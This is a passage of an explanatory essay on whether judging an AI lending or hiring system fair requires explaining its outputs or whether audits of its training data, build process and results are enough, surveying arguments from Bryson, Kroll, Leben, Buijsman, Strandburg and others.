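# Must an AI system's outputs be explained for it to be judged fair, or is auditing its data, construction and results enough?

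## What it takes to judge an AI system fair, and the evidence on offer

Banks, employers and government agencies use machine-learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. These programs work out their own rules from past cases, whereas older programs follow rules written by a programmer. Because the decisions matter a great deal to the people they affect, someone, such as a regulator, a court or the company itself, has to judge whether the system is fair. Some people hold that it is enough to check the data the system learned from, how it was built and the results it produces. Others hold that these checks can all miss unfairness unless someone also explains the results, or that people the system turns down have a right to hear why.

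### A lender and a refused applicant

Suppose a lender receives thousands of loan applications a month. It holds a few dozen entries for each applicant, such as income, debts, missed payments and postcode. It also has the same entries for past borrowers, with a note of whether each one repaid. That note is the label, which the model is trained to predict. The model predicts badly at first. A program repeatedly compares its predictions with the labels and adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) to bring the predictions a little closer. The finished model uses a new applicant's entries to estimate the chance of repayment, and the lender refuses everyone below a cut-off, say 90%. A woman whose estimate is 83% is refused, and she asks whether the lender treated her fairly.

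If the lender used a short points table, with so many points for income and so many off for each missed payment, the applicant could redo the sum on paper. A model that simple is called an interpretable model. If the lender used a neural network, she could read every parameter and still not understand its decision. The network mixes her entries together through many layers of arithmetic, so usually no single parameter stands for "missed payments", and the effect of her income depends on everything else in her file. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) calls the parameters of such networks "virtually incomprehensible for humans". Even a decision tree, which a person can in principle follow branch by branch, can't be explained without shortcuts once it has hundreds or thousands of branches.

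Anyone with access to an AI system can run it. As Shen (2022) points out in *Trust in AI*, a trained model is a fixed function, so the same entries always give the same output if the tester controls any random element. A tester can therefore resubmit an applicant's file with one entry changed and compare the outputs, which nobody can do with a loan officer.

### What she might be asking

"Was I treated fairly?" can mean several things, and the lender might have a good answer to one and a bad answer to another.

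She may suspect that the lender refuses people like her more often, such as women or members of an ethnic minority. Group fairness requires some rate, such as approvals or errors, to be equal or close across groups. There are many such requirements, and Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle* that in most cases no system can meet them all at once. Checking her suspicion takes the records of many applicants, not just her own file.

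Or she may think the lender got her own case wrong. Perhaps her credit file lists a debt she paid off years ago. She could tell a loan officer about it, but an automated process may not give her an equivalent chance, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) observe in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*. They also describe a system for deciding who qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. Such errors can affect many people. Matthews (2019), in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls*, cites figures for E-Verify, a US system (not an AI one) for confirming that employees may legally work. From 2006 to 2016, legal workers lost roughly 130,000 jobs because of its errors and started late in 580,000 more. In many of these cases the employer had never given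 the worker a chance to correct the record.

She may also accept that her data are right and that the lender treats groups alike, and still object to this way of deciding. That is a complaint about procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision is made rather than its result. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan take from the legal and philosophical literature two senses in which a decision can be arbitrary. A decision-maker may apply rules inconsistently, or may consistently apply a rule that has no good reason behind it, like a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Software helps prevent inconsistency, but it does not prevent baseless rules. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) describes how Retorio, a tool that scores job candidates on video, gave the same video much higher scores after testers digitally added a bookshelf or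 a pair of glasses. A tool like that might treat every ethnic group identically and still be a poor way to choose staff.

Some writers would call this last complaint a matter of legitimacy rather than fairness, though the applicant's objection is the same either way. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) uses legitimacy for the question of whether a system should have power over people at all, and fairness for the question of how the system's owners use that power. It puts the question of legitimacy first.

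### What the lender could hand over

If a regulator takes up her complaint and asks for evidence, the lender might start with its data. A training-data audit checks what data the system learned from, how the lender obtained them, whom they cover and what counted as the right answer. Here it would show which years and branches the old loans came from, how many borrowers belonged to each group, whether they had agreed to this use of their data, and whether a loan paid off six months late counted as "repaid". Matthews points to a format for this, the datasheet, which summarises when, where and how someone gathered a dataset and which uses they recommend.

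A process audit checks that the people who built and run the system followed agreed practices and kept records. For this, the lender would open its project files, which ought to show who was responsible at each stage, why the team chose this kind of model, and whom an applicant can ask for a human review. An output test examines only the system's results. It compares either approvals, refusals and later defaults across groups, or the decisions on pairs of nearly identical applications that differ in, say, the applicant's sex.

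The lender could also offer explanations. It could send the applicant a letter with the main reasons for her refusal, and give the regulator a report on which entries weigh most across all applicants.

These kinds of evidence overlap, and inconsistent use of the word "explanation" makes them harder to separate. Running her application again with only her race changed is an output test. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, treat the same experiment as a way to produce an explanation, since it reveals whether race made the difference in her case. They think this can satisfy the law without any look inside the model. Leslie and Briggs (2021) use the word more broadly in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, a workbook based on guidance from the Alan Turing Institute and the UK's data protection regulator. Their six types of explanation include who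 is responsible for the system, what data went into a decision and what steps the makers took against bias. An auditor would call most of that audit evidence. Deck and colleagues separate a narrow sense of "explainable AI", which covers only the inner workings of a model, from a broad sense that covers any information that helps people understand the system, including datasheets. Two people can therefore disagree about whether explanation is necessary but want the same documents from the lender.

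### Three things people call an explanation

A good part of the dispute turns on which of three things someone is demanding.

A step-by-step account describes in detail how the system got from the applicant's data to her 83%. For a neural network, the literal version is a log of every multiplication and addition. The lender could produce this log, but it would be useless to her. Explaining in human terms what each stage of the computation contributes is far harder.

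An individual explanation gives a person the reasons for the system's result in her case. It might read, "Your two missed payments and your existing debts counted most against you. With debts a third lower, you would have passed." Neither sentence retraces the system's computation. The second is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in her data would have changed the result.

A general description covers the model as a whole: what it predicts, from which data, how accurately, and within what limits. Beaudouin and colleagues call this a global explanation and compare it to a car's user manual, while a local explanation covers a single decision. Every applicant would get the same general description, so this applicant couldn't learn from it why she fell below the cutoff, though she might learn that the lender uses postcodes and have grounds to object to that. Beaudouin and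 colleagues also separate the learning phase from the operation phase. Explaining which entries led to her rejection means examining how the finished model handles her file, which belongs to the operation phase. To explain why the model gives weight to postcodes, someone has to examine the learning phase, including the old loans and the goal the lender set for training.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argued that explaining an individual decision does not require knowing the "flow of bits" through an AI system, just as explaining a human decision does not require tracing signals through neurons. They asked that an explanation let people work out at least one of three things: which factors mattered most, whether changing one of them would have reversed the result, or why the system treated two apparently similar people differently (or two apparently different people alike).

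They also proposed a way to check explanations. An explanation passes if someone relying on it alone would correctly predict the model's output for the applicant's entries, and would still do so when those entries change slightly. If the letter implies that she would pass with lower debts, but the model still refuses her when a tester lowers them, the letter was wrong. A regulator could measure how often explanations pass and set a minimum rate. However, the check only tests behaviour, so an explanation could pass it and still describe reasons quite unlike what goes on inside the model.

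Critics who call explanations infeasible often mean step-by-step accounts, while advocates who say people are owed an explanation mostly mean an individual one, so an argument against the first kind doesn't automatically count against the second.

### Where the dispute comes from

Beaudouin and colleagues trace research on explaining computer decisions to the 1970s and to expert systems, whose hand-written rules grew so complex that users could no longer follow them. The argument over fairness and accountability drew on three events of 2017. The models and the law have changed a good deal since then, but people on each side still use the same arguments.

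In January of that year, the US policy council (USACM) of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, issued seven principles in its *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017): awareness of bias, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. The council held institutions responsible for what their algorithms decide, even when nobody can give a detailed account of how an algorithm reached its result. It also encouraged institutions to explain both the procedure an algorithm follows and the specific decisions, above all in public policy. The ACM's European council joined USACM in a statement that May, as ACM SIGAI reported in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017).

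Both sides can cite this document. Its wording slightly favours audits, because the council wrote that institutions "should" routinely test for discriminatory harm and builders "should" keep a description of how they collected their data, but only encouraged explanation. However, the council also wanted regulators to promote ways for people to question a decision and obtain redress, and it is hard to question a decision without knowing something about the reasons for it.

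Doshi-Velez and colleagues published their report that November, after more than a dozen meetings of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. They compared explanation with two other tools for holding AI systems to account. The first, statistical evidence, can show that a lender approves more men than women when other factors are equal. Some discrimination shows up only in such totals, but they can't establish blame or innocence in any particular decision. The second, theoretical guarantees, are mathematical proofs that a system behaves as it should, like those behind encryption. They are the best evidence when someone can state the whole problem formally, but nobody can do that for most problems. Explanation suits messier cases, where objectives are unclear or the inputs may contain mistakes, but it takes engineering work and may reduce accuracy. They recommended holding AI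 systems, for now, to the same standard of explanation as humans.

That standard entitles people to fewer explanations than it may seem to, because society doesn't demand reasons for every human decision. The group found that it does so under three conditions: the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing whether it was a mistake has some value, and there is some reason to suspect one. The refused applicant easily meets the first two but may struggle with the third. She might suspect a mistake if she knows of a neighbour with the same finances who got the loan. Otherwise, without some account of her result, she may have no basis for suspicion.

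The third event was a debate at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, on whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued that it is not. The best-known exchange is reported second-hand in a reader's comment under *now andy hear one* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. According to the comment, LeCun mainly argued that testing is what matters in the end, as in medicine, where people took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Rich Caruana, another machine-learning researcher, replied that people can find some faults in the testing only if they can interpret the results.

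*Interpretable machine learning* (2019) recounts Caruana's example of a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that a hospital could admit those at highest risk. The model learned from the records of 14,199 patients that asthma lowers the risk of death, when in fact asthma raises it. The asthma patients had survived more often because doctors had treated them aggressively, and a hospital that relied on the model would have given such patients lower priority for admission. Because the pattern did exist in the data, a test on more records from the same source would probably have confirmed it. LeCun conceded only that one has to test carefully.

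How much that concession matters depends on how difficult careful testing is. The blog post describes interpretation as hugely important where new data come at a scientific or human cost, but unnecessary in a game like Go, where a computer can generate as much data as needed. Lending falls somewhere between the two, because a lender can see whether its borrowers repay but never learns whether the people it refused would have.

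Researchers still disagreed six years later. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Kyunghyun Cho compared deep learning to drug discovery and called interpretability extremely useful but perhaps not necessary, while Melanie Mitchell called it essential for assessing whether a system is robust and trustworthy. Both were discussing whether a system works well enough to rely on. The refused applicant might accept that the lender's model works well and still want to know why she was refused.

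## The case that audits suffice

Some researchers think a regulator can decide whether the lender is fair from a training-data audit, a process audit and output tests, without learning why its model gave this applicant 83%. The lender could still send her a letter with reasons, but the regulator wouldn't need it to reach a verdict.

The arguments that audits suffice come from several fields, and some are about making companies accountable or trusting a diagnosis rather than about fairness. A few of the people who make these arguments also want individual explanations.

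### The company audit

Bryson (2020) argues in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that the law doesn't require anyone to know exactly how an AI system works. This answers some senior AI professionals, who claim that a right to explanation would rule out the most advanced machine learning because nobody can have that knowledge. Auditors who examine a company look for records, and perhaps witnesses, to show that people followed the right procedures, and never ask how employees' synapses produced a decision.

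Bryson, a computer scientist, thinks AI teams can easily keep such records. Someone chose the learning method and the training data, and decided when the model was good enough to release and how to test for that. The team can write all of this down, and its software tools can log much of it automatically. In an earlier article in *AI & Global Governance*, Bryson (2018) also asked for logs of who wrote which code, when and why. She wanted companies to be liable for damage unless they could prove they had taken proper care.

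She still holds this view. InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency*, a May 2026 report on her talk at a software conference, reports her saying that audits under the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act are process audits, and that nobody will audit what each neuron in a network does. Auditors will ask whether the company followed best practice, which tests it ran and how it knew the product was ready.

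Her argument works only if records of what people did are enough to tell whether the lender acted properly, and if the model's inner workings matter no more to that question than employees' synapses do to a company audit.

The premise about inner workings is easier to attack. An auditor who finds an odd refusal at an old-fashioned bank doesn't need to examine the loan officer's brain, because she can question him, press him on his answer and compare it with the file. At our lender, no employee decided to refuse this applicant. The project files could record every choice the team made and still not show why the model gives so much weight to the applicant's postcode, because nobody chose that weight.

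Bryson grants that automation may leave fewer people to call as witnesses, but she thinks better records make up for this. She adds that testers can check the outputs of even the most obscure system. Her answer is fair, but it means the comparison with company audits doesn't support relying on process audits alone.

The comparison also counts only against demands for step-by-step accounts, because an explanation of an individual decision is more like what the loan officer tells the auditor. Bryson does not oppose explanation itself. In *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)* (2019), she calls an account of the human actions that led to a system's release "a very useful form of explanation". She objects to the excuse that a company can't answer for a model it doesn't fully understand.

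### Opacity as a choice

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody decided it was good enough to use and must have had grounds for thinking so. A regulator should ask for those grounds. If a lender has none, it has used a tool on people without knowing whether it was suitable, which Kroll would call malpractice.

He wants policy to put on record the assumptions behind a system, the choices its makers made, and their decisions that it was adequate for its purpose. The lender assumed that future borrowers would resemble past ones, and chose to predict repayment rather than, say, hardship. A manager accepted a certain rate of error and approved the launch. A reviewer could ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the team rejected, and whether those alternatives would have led to the same harm. In safety-critical fields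 such as aviation, builders already write an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended.

Kroll wants people to measure what goes into a system, what comes out and what happens afterwards, rather than rely on documents alone. Designers get things wrong about the world, and outsiders often can't see the documents.

One of his examples is a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. Good clothes go with higher income, so the pattern may be strong, but clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and the model should fail a proper review. A reviewer can easily catch the problem if "quality of clothing" is on the list of inputs. If the lender interviews people by video, the model might pick up on clothes without that input, and a reviewer would have to suspect this before testing for it.

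Kroll also argues against a right to individual explanations, mainly because they miss group effects. Suppose the lender refuses 30% of men and 45% of women with similar finances. Every refused woman could get a letter that truthfully mentions her debts, and none of the letters would reveal the gap. He adds that a system can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer as well as for a right one.

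The group argument shows that letters can't replace statistics, but it leaves open whether statistics can replace letters. In the caregiver case, an assessor recorded no foot problems for an amputee, and one wrong entry like that would barely change any group's totals. Kroll seems to accept some of this, since his ways of reviewing a system include the notices that US law requires for refused borrowers and European rights to correct one's data.

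A bigger difficulty is Kroll's premise that grounds always exist. He complains that companies too often apply learning methods to data without considering what the results should capture. He would blame the company for that, which seems right, but a regulator then needs to know how much care is enough. Kroll wrote in 2018 that the answer was "almost entirely unexplored".

### Medicines without mechanisms

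LeCun's point about aspirin holds for other drugs too. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century because experience and trials support it, though it remains uncertain why it works. Medical theories have often been a less reliable guide. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they expected that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of trials to show that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. More of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

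Where people know little about causes, a careful trial can be better evidence than a convincing explanation. If the most accurate systems are also the hardest to explain, a rule that favours explainable ones will deprive some patients of a correct diagnosis. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, defends using at least lower-risk medical AI that nobody can explain, provided it passes rigorous performance tests and administrative bodies review it. He allows explanation tools in that review but doesn't require them.

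Caruana's pneumonia model, which looks like a counterexample, correctly predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma who receive the usual care. The hospital would have gone wrong only by using it to judge who would be in most danger without that care. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and they could likewise limit a model's approval to the exact task on which someone has tested it.

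That answer is partly persuasive, but someone has to notice that the two questions differ, and Caruana argued that people notice this by reading the model.

Lending is also harder to test in a randomized trial than lithium. In a drug trial, researchers decide at random who gets the drug, so a difference between the groups is probably due to it. A lender doesn't choose its borrowers at random. It could approve a random sample of people below its cut-off and see who repays, but it would have to accept more defaults.

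Drug trials measure outcomes everyone agrees on, such as whether patients survive, but people disagree about what "fair" means. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and 800 of the men and 600 of the women would repay. A model that approved exactly those people would make no errors in either group, yet it would approve 80% of the men and 60% of the women. It would pass a fairness test that compares error rates and fail one that compares approval rates, and a regulator can't decide which test to use by doing more testing.

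### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory called computational reliabilism of when a doctor may believe a result she can't trace. If a system that calculates chemotherapy doses gives trustworthy results most of the time, she is justified in believing its next result, even if no one can follow the computation.

The theory needs some way to tell that a system is reliable, and they adopt four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

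- Verification and validation: developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: researchers check whether a result reflects the thing they are modelling or only the way they built the model.
- Track record: they look at how earlier implementations succeeded or failed.
- Expert knowledge: people who know the field judge the system and its results.

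Durán and Jongsma give the most weight to expert knowledge, because medicine depends heavily on it. They also include transparency as an indicator, which is surprising, since much of their article argues that transparency can't solve the problem. If the lender runs a second program to explain the first, it needs a reason to believe the second. If nobody can follow that one either, the lender has the same problem with the second program as it had with the first.

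This is a good objection to some post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a points table that the applicant can add up herself. A reliabilist can also answer it by testing the explaining program just as one would test the original, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed. Durán and Jongsma say their theory doesn't require transparency, but they also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. It is hard to see how both can be true. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they acknowledge that commentators worried most about the merits of reliabilism, particularly as an alternative to transparency.

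They also don't think a reliable result settles what to do. Suppose a system correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Two doctors accept the result and put safety first, but one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of the argument compelling but still saw reasons for fear, starting with this gap between believing a result and being justified in acting on it. The lender faces the same gap, because even if its 83% is entirely reliable, someone still has to defend a cut-off of 90%.

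### Finding discrimination in the totals

The philosopher Maya Krishnan addresses discrimination more directly in a 2020 paper, summarised in Pedeferri's *Against Interpretability* (2021). She argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as avoiding discrimination, and that they can often achieve that goal without it. Discrimination shows up in the distribution of outcomes, where people can correct it. Without knowing how the model reached any result, a regulator could count the lender's approvals and errors by group, order a change to the training data or the cut-off if the figures looked wrong, and count again.

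An audit of results can detect discrimination only if it shows up in the totals, and it might not. Suppose a lending model judges men accurately but does little better than chance with women, and approves 60% of each. The approval rates match, but many creditworthy women lose out to less creditworthy ones. Comparing the model's errors for men and women would reveal this, but only if the lender knew which of the women it refused would have repaid.

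An audit of outputs alone may also not be enough to choose a remedy, because the right remedy depends on the cause of the disparity. If the lender's staff used to record a late payment as a default more readily when the borrower was a woman, the lender should correct the labels. If the women who apply simply have lower incomes, correcting the labels will do nothing. Kroll warns that raising a minority group's credit scores could steer loans to members who can't repay them, and so leave the group with more defaults and a heavier burden. But a training-data audit might well find the cause, so this is a reason to look beyond the outputs rather than to demand explanations.

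### Are people any easier to read?

In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that regulators should not insist on explanations. He said that people can't explain how they do most things, so regulators should judge AI systems by their performance and run experiments to see whether they are biased. He has since become much more worried about AI. After he left Google, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that companies shouldn't scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". He was talking there about controlling advanced systems, and wasn't retracting what he had said about bias.

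Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think it is a double standard to ask software for its inner workings when we accept a few sentences of practical reasons from people. A loan officer may warm to a well-groomed applicant within seconds and later cite her income as the reason for the decision. Research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways, even when they try to be impartial. They also think that demanding more from software could keep better systems out of use.

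Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill disputes the second premise. Human minds are opaque in much the same way everywhere, and we have long experience of them, so we know roughly how a prejudiced loan officer will behave. AI systems learn from different data, for different goals, and change quickly, so they might discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. Hill relies on this general contrast more than on documented cases, so his argument supports closer scrutiny of AI but doesn't show that the scrutiny must take the form of explanations.

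Engineers can inspect and redesign a model, which nobody can do with a brain, so it is reasonable to hold models to a higher standard than people. The crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people after a flight-control program pushed the plane's nose down, supports this view. Knowing that the program did so because its data showed the nose too high would have been little use. Engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. But that reliance was a design decision, the sort of thing a process audit is supposed to find.

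Zerilli and colleagues only partly agree that audits suffice. They support a right to explanation and object only to its more technical forms. They want a system to report how much each main factor counted, or what would have changed the result, which is very close to the letter our applicant wants. They also accept that a stricter standard would probably be justified for AI that became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

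### What the audits would have to include

Supporters of audits don't all want the same kind. One lender might have immaculate project files but a model that refuses far more women than men with the same finances. Another might keep almost no records but have results that pass every test. Hinton's and Krishnan's arguments count against the first lender and give little reason to object to the second. Bryson and Kroll would object to the second lender's missing records however good its results were, because nobody could show that it had taken proper care. The second lender would also fall short on Durán and Jongsma's indicators, since a few good test results are no substitute for a track record and expert review.

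None of them lists every requirement, but their requirements can be combined. The training data should cover the kinds of people the lender will decide about, with enough cases from each group to test the results. The lender should have obtained the data lawfully and openly. It should record what counted as "repaid" and what the people who collected the data assumed, and it shouldn't reuse the data where those assumptions no longer hold.

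The build standards would mostly be those of good engineering. The lender would keep written requirements, a record of rejected alternatives, logs of its code and data, and a signed decision that the system was ready, with the supporting evidence. It would be able to reproduce any past result. Bryson would also prefer that the lender use the simplest kind of AI that does the job, which would sometimes make an explanation easy to give anyway.

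The lender would test the system before release and regularly afterwards, because borrowers and the economy change. It would measure accuracy on cases the model wasn't trained on and compare the model with the loan officers it replaces. It would compare approvals and errors across groups, using a fairness measure it had chosen and defended beforehand. It would also run pairs of applications that differ in a single entry, such as sex or postcode.

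The lender would do much of this work itself, so someone else has to check it. Bryson wants checks before a product is licensed, after a complaint or during routine inspections, and she assigns enforcement to ordinary prosecutors as well as specialist regulators. Da Silva relies on administrative bodies. Kroll would involve affected groups in the testing. Under these arrangements the refused applicant could complain to the regulator and have an error in her file corrected, but the lender wouldn't have to tell her why the model gave her 83%.

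## The case that people affected are owed an explanation

People who want the lender to explain its decision disagree about why. Some think an explanation would be useful because it might help the applicant find out whether the lender treated her fairly, or help the lender's own staff make better decisions. If something else did this better, their case for explanations would be weaker. Others think the lender owes her reasons even if it decided correctly and passed every audit. Hardly anyone in either group asks for a step-by-step account of the decision.

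### Evidence about one decision

Bank of America refused a credit card to an American called Joseph, although his FICO credit score was 820 out of a possible 850. US law entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, and the bank's letter mentioned a second score, from a company called SageStream. Joseph asked SageStream how it had calculated that score and got no satisfactory answer. The company used a neural network that drew on data such as phone, cable and payday-loan accounts, so its own engineers may not have known how the network produced the score.

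Leben (2023) discusses this case in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* and thinks Joseph was missing evidence. Someone in Joseph's position wants to know whether the refusal was fair, and an explanation is valuable to him to the extent that it helps him find out.

Counterfactual explanations can do this in two ways. The lender can show the applicant that some change within her control would have got her approved. "You would have passed with $2,000 less debt" is better evidence of fairness than the same sentence with $5,000, and much better than $5,000 and a change of career, because the larger changes would have required her to give up more of her other plans. The lender can also show that changes which ought not to matter would have made no difference, for instance that it would still have refused her if she had been a man. Leben bases this on a theory of fairness that allows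 people to be treated differently only because of things they could plausibly control. Under that theory, the lender may consider her late payments but not her parents' education or her friends' credit scores, however well they predict repayment.

Both kinds of evidence can look good when the decision was unfair. Suppose the model gives a woman applying for a loan 83% and would have given an otherwise identical man 87%. The cut-off is 90%, so the lender can truthfully tell her that lower debts would have got her the loan and that being a man wouldn't have. But the man would need to clear less debt to pass. Leben can answer this objection because he counts even a slight change in the likelihood of approval as worse than no change. His answer works only if the lender reports the estimates as well as the results.

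His view also depends less on explanations than it first appears to. Changing the sex on her application and running it again is an output test, which an auditor could do without telling her anything. It is harder for an auditor to judge what she could control, because that depends on her circumstances. If her debts come from hospital treatment, she may not accept that a fair lender would hold them against her.

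Leben thinks two common kinds of explanation are not essential. A feature attribution might show a refused loan applicant that her debts counted most against her, but in a complex model their effect depends on her other entries, so she can't work out how much lower her debts needed to be. He also thinks that a lender who has refused her fairly doesn't owe her advice on how to pass next time. The lender could cite her missed payments from the last six months, which she can no longer undo but could have avoided.

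### Disputing a refusal

The applicant may go further and want the decision overturned. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, points out that she could object to several things. If her file lists a debt she has paid off, she can find the mistake in a copy of her data. She hardly needs an explanation to find it among a few dozen entries, but with SageStream's data she would want to know where to look.

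Or she may accept that every entry is correct but object to how the lender interpreted them. Suppose she missed two payments while in hospital and has paid on time ever since. She has a good argument that those missed payments are a poor guide to whether she will pay in future, but she won't think to make it unless she knows they led to her rejection. Buijsman sees no good alternative to an explanation here, because she can't learn from her data and the model's accuracy figures what reasoning she has to answer.

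Buijsman does consider one alternative, a system proposed by Henin and Le Métayer that lets a person put forward a different rule and then tries to show that its own rule is better overall. He replies that with an opaque model nobody is sure where the line between approval and refusal runs, so it is hard to say how the person's rule differs from the model's. A tester could weaken this objection by resubmitting the person's file with small changes to find the nearby part of the line. But the tester would then have a counterfactual explanation, which somewhat supports Buijsman's point.

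Buijsman is more hesitant about whether explanations help engineers repair a model. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and the similar shape and colour make the reason easy to guess. Subtler mistakes are harder to diagnose from results alone. Even when engineers know the cause, they can often do little except retrain the model on different data. Buijsman admits that the hope of precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking.

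### Reasons inside the organisation

In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg argues that the debate has concentrated too much on the person affected by a decision. In a large organisation, some people set the goals, others turn the goals into criteria, and others apply the criteria to cases, and they all need reasons from one another. At our lender, these might be the board, an outside software firm and the loan officers.

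Strandburg argues that the law makes officials give reasons *because* their minds are hard to read and prone to bias, in reply to people who say that human minds are black boxes too. Nobody expects an accurate report of what went through an official's head. But someone who has to write down reasons for others to criticise tends to notice the gaps in them, as pupils do when a maths teacher makes them show their work.

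Much of this benefit remains when the model is opaque, because the software firm can still explain its choices, from the training data to the tests, and how loan officers should combine the estimate with whatever else they know. Bryson and Kroll want most of the same records, so up to this point Strandburg's argument supports a good process audit as much as it supports explanation. Strandburg also warns that confidentiality agreements often keep such records from the organisation that bought the tool.

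With an opaque model, however, nobody can read the rule and think of cases where it would go wrong. The pneumonia researchers had trained two models on the same data, a neural network and a less accurate model that people could read. The doctors and data scientists could in principle have foreseen that the asthma records would mislead a model, but they noticed the problem only when they read the simpler model. The neural network had presumably learned the same error. It might also have learned others that the readable model lacked, and the researchers had no way to tell.

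The loan officer has a similar problem. Suppose the applicant rings him about her stay in hospital, and he believes her. He can't tell whether the missed payments took one point off her estimate or ten, so he doesn't know whether leaving them out would bring her up to 90%. In Strandburg's comparison, a court can apply a blood alcohol limit without knowing why it was set at that level, but a judge can't sensibly depart from a recommended sentence without knowing its basis. The officer needs something like a feature attribution, and it has to be faithful, or he will correct for the wrong amount.

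Strandburg would make government agencies publish everything that can be explained about opaque models, rather than ban the models. She would leave it to legislators, courts and the public to judge whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

### Accurate advice and poor decisions

Buijsman's main argument is aimed at people who care only about results. In high-stakes work, a person usually makes the decision using the model's advice, so an accurate model leads to accurate decisions only if that person knows when to follow it. He cites studies in which people either ignored advice they should have taken or stopped thinking for themselves.

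In the first study, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023) asked 199 people to judge 16 hotel reviews each as genuine or fake. Participants judged each review alone, then saw a program's verdict and could change their answer. In the group that saw verdicts without explanations, accuracy went from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it.

Buijsman presents this as a waste of advice that was 86% accurate, because participants stuck to their own answer in 72% of disagreements. The original paper doesn't quite support that. The program was right 86% of the time in general, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on half of them, so nobody could have gained by simply following it. The 72% covers only cases where the participant was right and the program was wrong.

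When participants were wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the correct answer only 30% of the time (39% in a second group that also saw explanations). So without explanations, they kept their own answer about 70% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. I would have expected at least some difference, and its absence supports Buijsman's general point better than the figures he quotes. Participants could barely tell good advice from bad, although the task was hard and they did little better than chance on their own.

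Buijsman also cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which a model's stated accuracy barely affected how often people agreed with it. People told it was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those told it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time.

Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, looked for the opposite failing. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job and to pick candidates on mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's real score. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had a program that they knew was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. Recruiters with the 85% program spent less time and effort on each application than those with the 75% program, and judged less accurately. The more experienced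 recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

That effect seems to be small. In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critical blog post, Collins (2024) calculates that recruiters made the right choice 72.3% of the time with no program, 75.4% with the weaker one and 74.4% with the better one. The gap between the two programs was clearer on a measure that included the recruiters' confidence, but only just reached statistical significance. Dell'Acqua had also described the better program more favorably, which might have made people lazy whatever its accuracy. Collins is more struck that the better program would have scored 85% by itself, and he would take the recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

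The experiment supports Buijsman's premise, since the final decisions were more than ten points less accurate than the program, but it gives less support to his conclusion. None of the recruiters received explanations, so the study doesn't show whether explanations would have kept them attentive. A lender could also respond to the finding by removing the loan officer. Buijsman accepts that his argument from results does not count against an opaque system that still produces better results when people use it. He prefers to give AI a role in which a person can explain the final decision without it.

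### When the decision was right anyway

Suppose the applicant's data are correct, the lender treats men and women alike, and she would have defaulted. Explaining the refusal wouldn't improve the result, but some philosophers think she is still owed an explanation. Buijsman reports a parallel argument from Meyerson and Mackenzie that a court must let defendants present their evidence even when it could reach the right verdict without hearing them.

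The fullest argument of this kind is Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without ever telling him the charge or the rules. He lacks what she calls informed self-advocacy, meaning that he can't put his interests to the people in power, plan his life around their rules or hold them to account for mistakes. Her real-world example is IMPACT, a model that the Washington, D.C. school system introduced in 2009 to evaluate its teachers. Some lost their jobs because of their scores and couldn't find anyone to explain why.

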